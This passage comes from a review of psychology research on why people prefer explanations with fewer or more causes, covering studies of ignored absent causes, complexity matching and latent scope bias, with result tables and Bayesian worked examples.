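If each fault occurs in 80% of clocks, about 93% of clocks would have both problems. Of those, more than half would have all three faults, 14% would have only the worn gears and the winding malfunction, and 3% would have only the misplaced spring-plugs. Participants therefore had to judge which of two improbable atheist explanations was more likely.

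In Study 1, 291 people compared explanations that stated the absences explicitly. They answered on a scale from −5 to 5, and in the table below, positive numbers favour one cause. The correct odds in favour of one cause are 4:1 when faults are rare and 1:4 when they are common, so the two averages should be equal and opposite. But people favoured one cause by 1.8 points when faults were rare and still favoured it by 1.1 points when they were common. Among the 96 people who judged posterior probability and saw both kinds of problem, 43% favoured one cause throughout, as someone who ignored absences would, and 14% correctly switched to more causes when faults were common.

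Some participants might have taken the question to be about which fault was most responsible for the clock's problems. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo therefore ran a supplementary study that used no causal language and asked for the probability of all eight combinations of faults. When faults were common, people still gave the single fault a higher posterior probability than the pair. This is strong evidence that they were ignoring absences, because the list included "spring-plugs only" and "spring-plugs and worn gears" as separate options.

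Study 2 (389 people) was designed to make the absent causes harder to ignore. In one version, refilling Machine A uses both mineral and synthetic oil, Machine B uses only mineral oil, and Machine C uses only synthetic oil. If both oils are missing from the store-room, someone may have refilled A, or B and C, or all three. In the other version, Machine A takes four ounces of oil, the other two take two ounces each, and exactly four ounces are missing. Here it matters which machines were not refilled, because refilling all three would have used eight ounces.

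In Study 3, some of the 302 participants read about machines that were either on or off. Others read about machines that used electricity in both a high-power and a low-power mode, so that low-power mode, which replaced "off", was a cause with its own effect. The table gives the average judgments of posterior probability.

| Study and version | Causes present 20% of the time | Causes present 80% of the time |
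|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 2: absences make no difference to the outcome | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 2: absences change the outcome | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 3: each cause is present or absent | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| 3: each absence is replaced by another cause | 2.2 | −1.9 |

(The preprint's prose swaps the two rows for Study 2, as its own test of the difference shows.)

Making the absences matter reduced the error in Study 2 but did not remove it. The share of people who switched correctly rose from 16% to 34%. When participants wrote their own explanations, the share that mentioned an absent cause rose from 4% to 23%, so most people still left absences out. The averages were roughly equal and opposite only in the last version of Study 3.

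That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Once each absence becomes a cause, both explanations name three causes, so a person who disliked extra causes would also have stopped favouring one of them. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo acknowledge that ease of processing could also explain the result. The result does count against the ideas that people assume all causes are rare or think causes seldom occur together, since neither assumption should change when "off" becomes "low-power mode". The first version of Study 3 had much the same structure as the second version of Study 2, yet the averages at 80% were −0.9 and 0.7 respectively, so the size of the error evidently depends a good deal on the story.

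Ignoring absent causes also cannot explain Lombrozo's original results. When the base rates favoured the disease and the infection by 10:1, 39% of students still chose the syndrome. Those were already the agnostic odds, so someone who merely ignored absent causes would have chosen the pair. The preference must therefore have at least one other source, strong enough to outweigh odds of 10:1.

### Efficient methods and useful causes

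The preference for fewer causes may not be specific to explanations. Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman of the University of Waterloo, who ran the seven experiments with 2,820 participants, suggest that people like to achieve goals efficiently and that explaining something is one such goal. According to the abstract of their 2024 paper *Doing things efficiently*, reprinted by Neuroscience News, participants learned about methods of producing an outcome that used fewer or more causes. Some judged which method was the more appealing explanation of the outcome, and others judged which was the more appealing way to produce it.

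Rost quotes several of the problems in *BRAIN LESSONS*. In one, Gozo flies are usually grey but turn purple if they eat either the mineral calion or both alion and balion. One group had to explain why a fly was purple, and another had to choose what to feed a fly to turn it purple. When given no statistics, people in both groups preferred the single mineral. Sehl and colleagues argue that this option requires fewer causes, whether the aim is to describe what produced the colour or to produce it.

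In other experiments they added statistics. Tulver rocks become purple 90% of the time after exposure to ancon, and rough 90% of the time after exposure to bancon. Cancon makes them both purple and rough, but only 65% of the time. If the first two work independently, together they produce both changes 81% of the time. Rost reports that when two causes produced both changes more often than one did, people were more likely to choose them, both as the explanation and as the method. According to the abstract, the preference for simpler options often weakened and reversed once people had statistics. The University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals* therefore overstates the result when it says that participants "consistently favoured the simpler options".

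People may give similar answers to the two questions for different reasons. A person might choose calion as the explanation because one meal seems more probable than two, and choose it as the method because it is less work. The base rate of a cause offers a better test, because it matters when someone is working out what happened but should matter much less when they can apply the cause themselves. Sehl says that people found common causes more appealing for both purposes. This is some evidence that they judge explanations and methods by the same standard, although a common mineral may also appeal as a method because it is easier to get.

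Pacer and Lombrozo had already suggested a practical reason for preferring fewer root causes. People can use a root cause to predict everything that follows from it, and treating it may prevent several problems at once. If this usefulness explains the preference, the preference should be stronger when the root cause reliably produces its effects. They tested this in their fourth experiment, with 117 participants and the diamond structure. The cases always favoured the shorter explanation by 2:1. But of the aliens with Hummel's disease, 18 of 19 had both of the other diseases in one version, 18 of 27 in another, and 18 of 39 in the third.

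People chose Hummel's disease more often when it was more strongly linked to the others, as Pacer and Lombrozo had predicted. Even with the weakest link, 53% chose it, compared with the 33% that the frequencies would justify.

But this result may not support the usefulness account. The longer explanation was that Hummel's disease had caused the other two, and in the weakest version this was probably false. About 44% of aliens without Hummel's had both of the other diseases anyway. At that rate, 17 of the 39 aliens with Hummel's would have had both even if it had no effect, and 18 did. In the strongest version, about 7 would have had both, and 18 did. So people had a good reason, unrelated to usefulness, to doubt the weak cause. The 2:1 ratio compares how often the combinations of diseases occurred, not how often Hummel's disease was responsible.

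The efficiency account fits the finding about root causes fairly well. Someone who wanted to give an alien the symptoms in the diamond would only have to start one disease, Hummel's, which could then produce the others. The shorter explanation mentions fewer diseases but would take two separate actions. Efficiency would also explain why explanations with fewer causes remain satisfying when people already have the probabilities. It explains less well why the number of causes affects judgments of probability, unless people mistake an appealing explanation for a likely one.

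### When is the preference an error?

One defence of the preference is that it approximates Bayesian reasoning. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), among others, for the idea that people value qualities such as simplicity because they use them to estimate probabilities. When the causes are independent and equally rare, one cause is more probable than two on either reading, so someone who just counted the causes would get the right answer without knowing the base rates or multiplying probabilities.

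Ignoring absent causes is also sensible in such cases. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo give the example of Alice, who gets a glass of water, probably because she is thirsty. A full atheist explanation would add that she is not watering her plants, putting out a fire or studying how water bends light, and the list could go on for ever. Considering all of these would waste effort and, when the alternatives are rare, would seldom change the answer.

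The defence is much weaker once people know the base rates. Favouring one cause makes sense because two causes usually have a lower prior, but the base rates already reflect this. Anyone who works out the odds from them and then gives the single cause an extra advantage is counting the same consideration twice. The 13-point advantage in the 2022 study therefore looks like an error in judgments of probability, though not in judgments of satisfaction.

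Favouring fewer causes might still be a useful error if people are bad at calculating probabilities, since a rough rule can sometimes correct a poor estimate. The preprint *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* offers some support. In two studies with 766 participants, people used simplicity more when their goal was to judge accurately than when it was to judge efficiently. They generally combined it with information about probability, and those who used it tended to be slower and more accurate. This is evidence against the view that people count causes to save effort. But whether the rule makes people more accurate must depend on the problems, because it will do well wherever a single cause really is more probable than several.

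Ignoring the absence of causes becomes an error when the causes are common and the explanation rules some of them out. In a poor region, for example, bad schooling and unaffordable housing may each affect most people and may make each other worse. An explanation that includes one and excludes the other is then much less probable than it sounds. Absences can also matter in practice, because a doctor who correctly diagnoses one disease without checking for a second may leave the second untreated.

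The preference is harder to defend if people favour a single cause because its description is easier to read. Rewording an explanation doesn't change how probable it is, so people who judge probability by the wording are making a mistake, even if they happen to pick the right answer. An explanation that is easy to read may still be the better one to remember or pass on.

A preference for useful causes can be reasonable. Someone who wants to prevent a problem has good reason to look for a root cause they can change, even if it is not the most probable explanation. But the choice can affect what they believe afterwards, as it did in Pacer and Lombrozo's third experiment, where people who chose the single root cause then misremembered how many aliens had it.

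## When do people prefer explanations with more causes?

An explanation with two causes can be more probable than an explanation with one, despite a lower prior probability, if it fits the evidence better. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, give the example of a plane crash. A failed landing system would normally be a more probable explanation than a failure of both the wings and the engine, but it would not explain black smoke from the engine before the crash.

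People rarely know the exact priors and likelihoods. In their opponent heuristic account, Johnson and colleagues propose that people guess them from the number of causes, using two opposing rules of thumb. People take few causes as a sign of a high prior and many causes as a sign of a good fit, meaning a high likelihood. They can adapt their use of these rules to the situation. Someone who expects a subject to involve many causes can give the first rule less weight, and someone who knows that every cause always produces its effects doesn't need the second.

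Some of the support comes from a task that didn't involve causes. In an earlier study by Johnson and others, when people chose curves to describe the points on a graph, they picked more complicated curves than the data justified. They also thought the complicated curves passed closer to the points, even when the fit was the same.

### Guessing the prior and the fit

In Study 1, 71 online participants read about the illnesses of elves and other invented creatures. A Yewlie infection can cause both feverish muffets and wrinkled ears, while Hepz's disease can cause only feverish muffets and Aeona's syndrome only wrinkled ears. The problems gave no probabilities.

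One group judged the priors by saying whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have only the Yewlie infection or both of the other diseases. The other group judged the fit by saying whether an elf with only the Yewlie infection or an elf with both of the other diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. The scale ran from −5 for one disease to 5 for two, so negative numbers favour one cause, the reverse of the clock experiments. The average was −2.19 for the priors and +1.41 for the fit, as the account predicts.

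The second rule looks weaker when people rate each explanation separately. In a supplementary study, 173 participants rated the prior of one disease 5.5 out of 10 on average, and the prior of two diseases 3.0. They rated fit only slightly higher for two diseases (7.5) than for one (7.1).

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo had found the opposite for fit, that people expect one disease to produce the symptoms more reliably than two. In a supplementary study they reproduced both results, and they traced the difference partly to what each wording implied about whether one disease's symptoms occur together. If every disease causes each of its symptoms 80% of the time, two separate diseases cause both symptoms in 64% of cases (80% × 80%). A single disease also causes both in 64% of cases if its symptoms are independent, but in 80% if they always occur together, and in as few as 60% if they tend to occur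 apart. The elf problem is consistent with all three. People may therefore judge fit from details of the story as well as from the number of causes, so we can't conclude that they generally expect more causes to fit better.

### When causes do not always produce their effects

If each cause always produces its effects, both explanations fit perfectly and there is nothing to guess. Johnson and colleagues therefore predicted a weaker preference for one cause when the effects are uncertain. In Study 2, 66 participants each saw four problems like Treda's and chose the most satisfying explanation. Where the effects were uncertain, the single disease had a lower percentage than each of the other two, so that the explanations would fit about equally well. (For example, two diseases that each work 90% of the time both work 81% of the time.)

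| How often each of the two diseases causes its symptom | How often the single disease causes both symptoms | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −3.81 |
| 90% | 80% | −3.00 |
| 80% | 65% | −2.50 |
| 70% | 50% | −2.48 |

Uncertainty weakened the preference for one disease, but the preference stayed strong. Part of the change may be a mistake with the percentages, because someone who compares 90% with 80% and forgets to multiply will think the pair of diseases fits better. Johnson and colleagues reply that the gap between the percentages grows from 10 to 20 points down the table, so this mistake should make the preference fall steadily, but it levels off. Their reply doesn't rule out that people favour whichever explanation has the higher percentages, since those people would change their answer once, when the percentages first differ, and then stick to it.

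Replacing the percentages with words is a better test. In another supplementary study, 145 people judged which explanation was most likely. The average was −3.57 when the diseases always caused their symptoms, −2.00 when the problem gave percentages, and −2.90 when it said that each disease caused its symptoms in "many, but not all" cases. The effect of uncertainty was less than half as large without percentages, but it didn't disappear. If "many" means the same percentage for every disease, uncertainty should, if anything, have strengthened the preference for the single disease, because the pair produces both symptoms only when both diseases cause theirs.

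In the same study, 138 other people rated the probability of each explanation separately. The one-disease explanation led by 42 percentage points when the effects were certain, by 29 when the uncertainty was given in percentages, and by 36 when it was described in words. Uncertainty seems to make people more willing to accept several causes, but the effect is modest.

Study 3 offered a third explanation with three diseases, one for each of an elf's three symptoms. The 99 participants included in the analysis had to divide 100% among the explanations. (The averages below don't add up to exactly 100% because the researchers accepted totals between 80% and 120%.)

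| Explanation | Diseases "always" cause their symptoms | Diseases "sometimes" cause their symptoms | Researchers' benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disease | 68% | 63% | 54% |
| Two diseases | 21% | 24% | 30% |
| Three diseases | 13% | 14% | 16% |

The two groups' answers differed only slightly, and the difference was barely significant. Johnson and colleagues add that the answers for uncertain effects were probably more accurate, because they were closer to the benchmark. But the benchmark assumes that each disease has the same prior, that two diseases have that prior squared and three have it cubed, and that these add up to 100%. This implies a base rate of 54% for each disease, which is very high. With base rates of 20%, the benchmark would be about 81% for one disease, 16% for two and 3% for three, and people who read "always" would have been closer to it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge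 that the benchmark need not be correct. Without base rates, the study can't show which group judged more accurately.

### Physical and social systems

People may also expect some subjects to involve more causes than others. Johnson and colleagues wrote twelve stories, three each about physical systems, living things, artefacts and social life. In one physical story, ultraviolet waves show frequency oscillations and irregular feedback. In one social story, a volleyball team has good teamwork and positive reinforcement. Collective flourishing can cause both, while mutual trust can cause only the teamwork and precision leadership can cause only the reinforcement.

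In Study 4, 174 people judged either the priors or the fit. In Study 5, 390 people chose the most likely explanation, with effects that were either certain or uncertain. A supplementary study asked 73 people whether they expected a single cause or several in each case, without offering them any explanations. The table gives the averages, and negative numbers again mean that people favoured one cause.

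| Type of system | General expectation | Prior | Fit | Chosen explanation, certain effects | Chosen explanation, uncertain effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −0.26 | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Living things | 1.62 | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Artefacts | −0.79 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social | 2.97 | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

As the account predicts, people favoured one cause more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. However, the last two columns contain no positive numbers. People generally expected social events to have several causes, but still preferred the single cause when choosing between two specific explanations.

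The account does not easily explain the results for social systems. People gave one cause and two causes about the same prior probability, and when the effects were certain, both explanations fitted equally well. Combining only these two judgments should have left people with no preference, but they favoured one cause by 1.81 points. Johnson and colleagues suggest that stating the percentages may have stopped people from using the number of causes to judge the fit. That could explain why they did not favour two causes, but not why they favoured one.

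The opponent heuristics may describe how people guess the prior and the fit without fully explaining their final choice. A direct preference for fewer causes, like the one Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found, would explain the rest.

People's general expectations also don't match their choices. They expected living things to have more causes than artefacts, yet favoured one cause slightly more strongly for living things. Johnson and colleagues suspect that people underestimate how complicated an artefact is until they read about its parts. With only three stories of each type, the mismatch could also come from the particular stories the researchers wrote.

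### Everyday explanations and mechanisms

Zemla and colleagues (2017) found that people preferred more causes when they rated explanations that others had written for one another. The researchers chose eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with three answers to each. Each of 235 participants rated one answer on its quality and twenty other features, including complexity.

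More complex answers received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.49. Since an answer can seem complex just because it is detailed, the researchers also drew a causal diagram of each one and counted its root causes. The correlation between this count and quality was 0.64, and it hardly changed when they controlled for how much each answer explained. But longer answers and better-written ones also received higher ratings. When the researchers controlled for both, the figure for root causes fell to 0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. With 24 answers that differed in so many ways, it is hard to isolate the effect of the number of causes.

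Their second experiment, with 90 participants, controlled the content more closely. For each of six questions, the researchers wrote two answers with different causes and joined them to make a third. One question asked why China's population was not falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people, and the other was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. The combined answer was rated higher than the average of its two parts for all six questions, and 75 of the 90 participants rated combined answers higher overall. But the combined answer was rated clearly higher than the better of its two parts for only three questions.

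The combined answer, unlike the pair of diseases in Treda's case, includes the answers it competes with, so it can't be more probable than either of them. But participants were rating how good an explanation was, and they may have assumed that all the causes were real, though one answer cited a falling death rate when the rate had risen slightly. Someone can consistently believe that the first answer is more likely to be entirely true and that the combined answer explains more.

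Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. If so, the preference for more causes should disappear when one cause already guarantees the outcome, as the syndrome does in Treda's case. Before reading the answers, their participants had also said that a good answer should give several reasons. But the combined answers usually gave more reasons than participants had asked for, and still received higher ratings.

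Another possible reason is that everyday explanations usually describe mechanisms. An explanation of why the antique clock runs slow, for instance, might add that the teeth of its worn gears slip. In 2023, Zemla and colleagues reported five experiments on this idea. According to Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, the experiments used the same causal structure as the clock problem, and information about mechanisms either weakened the preference for one cause or strengthened the preference for several. Zemla and colleagues argue that each additional cause allows for another mechanism, and that a fuller account of how things work gives people a greater sense of understanding.

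Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, found that people were more satisfied with explanations when they thought they had learned something useful, but their satisfaction was only weakly related to how much they had actually learned, as measured by tests. An explanation with several mechanisms could therefore be satisfying because it seems informative, whether or not the reader learns more from it. The evidence is mixed, though, because in the Reddit study, answers that people said taught them something new did not reliably get higher quality ratings.

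### One effect or several

The number of effects may explain much of the difference between Treda's case and China's population. Treda has two separate symptoms, whereas China's population is a single outcome that several causes may contribute to.

Liquin and Lombrozo compared causal structures directly in their study of 544 adults. Each participant read one explanation with a single cause and one with two. The preference changed with the structure:

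| Causal structure | Preference |
|---|---|
| Two separate effects, as in Treda's case | Strongly for one cause |
| One effect, with two causes that are sufficient only together | Modestly for one cause |
| One effect, with two causes that are each sufficient alone | For two causes |

Two keys that must turn together to open a vault are an example of the second structure. Rain and a sprinkler that both wet a lawn are an example of the third, because either alone would wet it.

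The reversal is surprising at first, since the third structure is the one where the second cause is least necessary. But people may reason that two causes give the effect two chances to occur. Suppose that each cause produces the effect 60% of the time when it is present, and that the causes work independently. One cause produces the effect 60% of the time, while at least one of two succeeds 84% of the time:

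1 − (40% × 40%) = 84%

Whether this makes two causes more probable depends on the base rates. If each cause is present 20% of the time, and each explanation states that no other cause is present, the prior odds are 4:1 in favour of one cause. The posterior odds are then:

4 × (60% / 84%) ≈ 2.9

The one-cause explanation is still nearly three times as probable as the two-cause explanation. Adding a second cause that works no better than the first can at most double the chance of the effect, which isn't enough to overcome prior odds of 4:1 in favor of one cause. But if each cause were present half of the time, the prior odds would be even, and two causes would be more probable. Preferring two causes can therefore be good reasoning when the causes are common and an error when they are rare.

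When Liquin and Lombrozo gave participants matching base rates and likelihoods, the preference for one cause weakened, and the preference for two causes sometimes reversed. This fits the idea that people who lack these probabilities guess them from the number of causes and how those causes combine.

A single cause is also less attractive when it can't produce the effect alone. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that people prefer to name all the factors that are together sufficient for an effect, rather than only the factor that distinguishes it from a case where the effect did not occur. If one match lights and another doesn't, the distinguishing factor may be that someone struck the first, but striking it would not have lit it without oxygen. This finding is compatible with Liquin and Lombrozo's result for causes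 that are sufficient only together, because people in their comparison could choose a single cause that explained the effect, while striking the match is only part of an explanation.

### Matching the explanation to the event

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose the complexity-matching hypothesis, which is that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. In their first three studies, they varied the number of details in the event. Some people read that a university was having a great year because it had entered a top-twenty list. Others also read that 90% of its graduating students would have a job or a place in graduate school, and that its new students had excellent school grades.

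In Study 1, 286 people predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 5.6 for events with three details and 5.0 for events with one. In Study 2, 201 people wrote their own explanations. Those for three-detail events were longer (31 words against 26), and independent raters judged them more complex (4.5 out of 10 against 4.0). But the number of causes was almost the same (1.29 against 1.26), so people had mostly said more about each cause instead of adding causes.

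In Study 3, 523 other people rated some of these explanations. Each additional point of complexity raised satisfaction by about half a point on a nine-point scale for three-detail events, and by about a quarter of a point for one-detail events. People therefore preferred more complex explanations for both, but more strongly for the complex events. This result is weaker than the hypothesis may suggest, since under full matching people would prefer less complex explanations for less complex events. Matching alone cannot explain the strong preference for one cause in Treda's case.

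An explanation also has more to account for when there are more details, so Study 4 held the number of details at two and varied whether they were consistent. The 253 participants expected a more complex explanation when one detail was good and the other bad (5.7 out of 9) than when both were good or both bad (5.2), so the length of the description cannot be the only reason. But participants may still have been judging how well an explanation would fit the details, since a single cause that improved a university's ranking would not normally make its other results worse.

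Lim and Oppenheimer considered a similar account, based on the trade-off Johnson and colleagues describe. In a preliminary test, people did assign a higher prior and a lower likelihood to explanations they saw as less complex. But when Lim and Oppenheimer tried to test the trade-off itself, they could not interpret the results, so the reason for the matching remains unclear.

*Paradoxical parsimony* (2024) used computer simulations to work out how an ideal reasoner should choose between theories when some variables are hidden. It measured the simplicity of a whole theory rather than counting causes. The more hidden variables there were, the more strongly the reasoner should favour simpler theories. But when the visible pattern was harder to summarise, hidden factors should play a larger part in the explanation. Human judgments followed both principles. The second resembles complexity matching,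 but the first is a reason to be careful about adding causes just because much of a system is hidden.

### Which results conflict?

Some of the apparent conflict comes from different measures of complexity. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo exclude Lim and Oppenheimer's studies from their comparison of earlier research because those studies used ratings of complexity, which may not match the number of causes. The explanations in Study 2 show how much the two can differ. Someone who asks for a more complex explanation may want a second cause or more detail about one cause.

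The Reddit study is harder to dismiss because Zemla and colleagues counted root causes, as did Pacer and Lombrozo, who found a preference for fewer. But Pacer and Lombrozo's participants chose between rival explanations of the same symptoms, while each Reddit participant judged a single answer. People could like an answer that covers several contributing causes and still prefer one root cause when choosing between two explanations.

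Familiar material can't explain the conflict by itself. Johnson and colleagues kept the causal structure the same and found a weaker preference for one cause in stories about waves, clocks and volleyball teams than in stories about invented diseases, but the preference never reversed. When Liquin and Lombrozo changed the structure, it did reverse. This is the best evidence that the number of effects and the way causes combine matter more than whether the subject is familiar. But structure can't fully explain the conflict either, because information about mechanisms also changed people's preferences in problems with the same causal structure as the clock story.

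Results still conflict on whether people expect explanations with more causes to fit better. Differences in wording explain part of the conflict, but neither result can be treated as a general rule until researchers know what people assume when a problem doesn't say how the effects are related.

The conditions below should strengthen or weaken the preference for fewer causes. Most have only a moderate effect, so people may still favour one cause when only one condition in the right-hand column applies. People are most likely to prefer several causes when those causes contribute to one outcome and the task is to judge how fully an answer explains it.

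| Condition | Stronger preference for fewer causes | Weaker preference, or a preference for more |
|---|---|---|
| Effects to explain | One cause accounts for several separate effects | Several causes contribute to one effect |
| Reliability | Each cause always produces its effects | Causes produce their effects only some of the time |
| Subject | Physical systems | Social life |
| Task | Choose between rival explanations | Judge how good an answer is |
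| Detail | The explanation only names the causes | The explanation describes how each cause works |
| Event | Few details, all pointing the same way | Many details, or a mixture of good and bad |

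## Do people mark down explanations that predict unobserved effects?

Half of the Tokolo, an invented tribe in the Amazon, are hunters, and half are spear fishermen. Both groups carry spears, but the fishermen also carry nets. You meet a tribesman who has a spear, and you don't know whether he has a net. Is he more likely to be a hunter or a fisherman? Sussman, Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2013), in *Latent scope bias in categorization*, gave 45 people this problem and others like it, and they chose the equivalent of the hunter two thirds of the time.

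The number of causes can't explain this preference, because each answer places the man in one group. "Hunter" has narrow latent scope and "fisherman" has broad latent scope, because only "fisherman" also predicts a net.

### Why the unseen net should not matter

Suppose that the tribe has 100 members. All of them carry spears, so seeing a spear rules nobody out.

| What you know about the man | Hunters who fit | Fishermen who fit |
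|---|---|---|
| He has a spear | 50 | 50 |
| He has a spear and a net | 0 | 50 |
| He has a spear and no net | 50 | 0 |

Finding out about the net would settle the matter. Until then, the man is equally likely to belong to either group.

The general proof uses Bayes' rule, by which the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Let B be the broad explanation and N the narrow one. Both predict the observed effect X, and only B predicts the unobserved effect Y. The likelihood ratio is then P(X | B) / P(X | N), and Y does not appear in it. It may seem that Y should count against B, since B has one more way to turn out wrong. But each likelihood already covers both possibilities, that Y is present and that it is absent:

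P(X | B) = P(X and Y | B) + P(X and no Y | B) = 1 + 0 = 1

P(X | N) = P(X and Y | N) + P(X and no Y | N) = 0 + 1 = 1

B makes Y certain and N rules it out, but the totals are the same, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. In the tribe, the odds are 1:1. If there were twice as many fishermen as hunters, the odds would be 2:1 in favor of the fisherman, and the unseen net would still make no difference.

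The same is true when causes are less reliable. *Cognition as Sense-Making* (Johnson, 2017) gives the example of two murder suspects, Professor Plum and Colonel Mustard. Either man would have dented the candlestick 80% of the time. The carpet would be muddy 99% of the time if Mustard did it and 1% of the time if Plum did, because the dog occasionally brings in mud. A dent and a muddy carpet make Mustard 99 times as likely as Plum to be guilty, while a dent and a clean carpet make Plum 99 times as likely as Mustard. But if someone washed the floor before the detectives could check it, they have only the dent, and the two men are equally likely to be guilty.

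The proof assumes that the reason Y is unknown has nothing to do with whether Y is present. If you would probably have noticed a net, then not having noticed one is evidence that the man is a hunter. How you came to see the spear can matter too. Suppose you glimpsed just one of the man's possessions, at random. You would see a spear every time if he were a hunter but only half the time if he were a fisherman, so the odds would be 2:1 for the hunter. Sussman and colleagues make a similar point about drawing a red ball from one of two urns, and suggest that participants answer as if they had made a random draw, although the tribe problem doesn't describe one.

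Observed scope, by contrast, does matter, and people generally get this right. In *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, Stephan (2023) cites a study in which participants explained the symptoms of a woman named Cheryl. They preferred pregnancy to a stomach virus, which explains only one of her symptoms. However, Johnson reports that people count a failed prediction against an explanation far more heavily than they count a successful one in its favour, even when there is no clear reason to.

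### Spells, blood tests and a shaved head

When Khemlani and colleagues first tested latent scope, they could have found a preference in either direction. People who like explanations that cover many observed effects might also like those that cover many possible ones. Or they might prefer the explanation that most closely matches what they have seen.

Four of the experiments used spells from an invented Harry Potter story. In one problem, Delimenta causes lumps and spots, while Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Nothing else causes any of them. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Paid volunteers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each saw four problems like this and four control problems in which only the broader spell fitted, for example because Daryl had bumps.

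The table gives the results for the problems that both explanations fitted. It leaves out Experiment 1c, which asked about symptoms instead of spells.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 30 | Write down the most satisfying explanation | 72% | 7% |
| 1b | 31 | Rate how likely each spell is, from −3 to 3 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 1d | 26 | Choose the more likely spell | 80% | 20% |
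| 2 | 25 | Rate how likely each disease is, from −3 to 3 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 37 | Choose the most satisfying of four explanations | 64% | 36% |

In Experiment 1a, participants could type any answer, including that they couldn't tell. Only 21% of the answers favoured neither spell. Participants evidently understood the task, since they named the broad spell in 95% of the control problems.

The ratings in Experiment 1b suggest that the preference is fairly mild. The two spells' ratings differed by only 0.39 points, compared with 3.5 points in the control problems. A slight preference can produce a large majority when everyone has to name one spell, so the percentages in the other experiments don't show how strongly people felt. The control problems may also have influenced the ratings, because the broad spell was always the right answer to them and participants might have wanted to balance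 their answers. Khemlani and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without those problems. The 15 new participants still rated the narrow spell higher, by 0.80 points.

People might also take "we don't know whether Daryl has bumps" to mean that he has none. To prevent this, the instructions for Experiment 1b said that participants were examining Daryl from another room, with a spell that revealed only some of his symptoms. Experiment 1c tested whether this had worked. Thirty people rated how likely it was that a patient had a symptom nobody had observed. Their average rating was 0.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale, for symptoms that only the broad spell causes, and 1.25 for symptoms that both spells cause. On average, people did not treat unobserved symptoms as absent.

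This result is hard to reconcile with Experiment 1b. If Homorula always causes bumps and nothing else does, Daryl is as likely to have bumps as to have been hit by Homorula. People who think the bumps are as likely as not should rate the two spells equally. However, different people answered the two questions. An average near the middle could also combine some people who assumed the symptom was absent with others who assumed it was present. And a leaning as small as the one in Experiment 1b would be hard to detect among 30 people.

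The rating of 1.25 is odd as well. If both spells cause spots, Daryl must have spots, and the rating should have been close to 3. Some participants may have read "causes" as "can cause". A spell that produces only some of its symptoms each time might produce lumps less often if it has three possible symptoms than if it has two, and then Delimenta really would be the better answer. Experiment 1d excluded this reading by saying that each spell "always causes" its symptoms. It also said that the two spells were equally common, at between 1% and 5%. Participants still chose the narrow spell 80% of the time, although this task gave them no way to answer that the spells were equally likely. (Stephan argues that much of the apparent bias depends on response formats like this one and on the wording of the question.)

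Experiment 2 again used diseases and blood tests, in problems like the one about Vellereum and Pythium. Participants read that the result was missing because the laboratory was behind with its work. They also read how common each disease was. In one version, a doctor who sees about 750 patients a year diagnoses 75 with the narrow disease and 38 with the broad one. The ratio of the narrow disease to the broad one varied from 2:1 to 1:2. Because the ratios were symmetrical, someone who used them properly would have given both diseases about the same average rating. Instead, people rated the narrow disease higher, and the ratios had no reliable effect on the rating of either disease.

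This makes it less likely that people prefer narrow explanations because they assume narrow causes are more common. But it is a weak test of whether base rates can change the preference, since there were only about 20 ratings of each disease at each ratio. The participants also seem to have found the task difficult. In the control problems, where the narrow disease alone could not explain the results, they rated the broad disease only about 0.7 points higher. Khemlani and colleagues suspect medicine was less engaging than Harry Potter, and they make no strong claims about base rates.

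Experiment 3 used explanations that other volunteers had written for strange events. In one event, George dyed his hair black and then shaved his head. The narrow explanations were that he disliked the colour or had found lice, and the broad ones were that he was having a mid-life crisis or joining a fraternity. A separate group had judged that the broad explanations would cause a wider variety of events (3.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.3 for the narrow ones). Participants reliably preferred the narrow explanations for six of the ten events and the broad ones for one.

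This experiment is closer to ordinary life, but its results are also the easiest to explain without a bias. Finding lice is a good reason to shave one's head, whereas most mid-life crises don't involve head-shaving. Khemlani and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow explanations may have had higher likelihoods.

The samples were small throughout, but the free-response result has held up. In *The latent scope bias*, Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues repeated Experiment 1a with new materials and 187 people. When they asked for the most satisfying explanation, 55% of the answers favoured the narrow one and 8% the broad one. When they asked for the most likely explanation, the figures were 62% and 6%. So the preference is real in this task, although about a third of all answers were noncommittal, which is the correct response.

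### Tribes and monsters

Sussman and colleagues tested whether people show the same preference when they sort things into groups. Besides the tribe, their first experiment included the players in a school band, the guests at a wedding and the employees of two technology companies. In the band, for instance, the trumpet players have a star on the front of their shirts, while the trombone players have that star plus a moon on the back. Participants read in every problem that the two groups were about the same size. They chose the narrow group two thirds of the time when the known features fitted both groups, but only 11% of the time in the control problems, where a feature such as a net pointed to the broad group.

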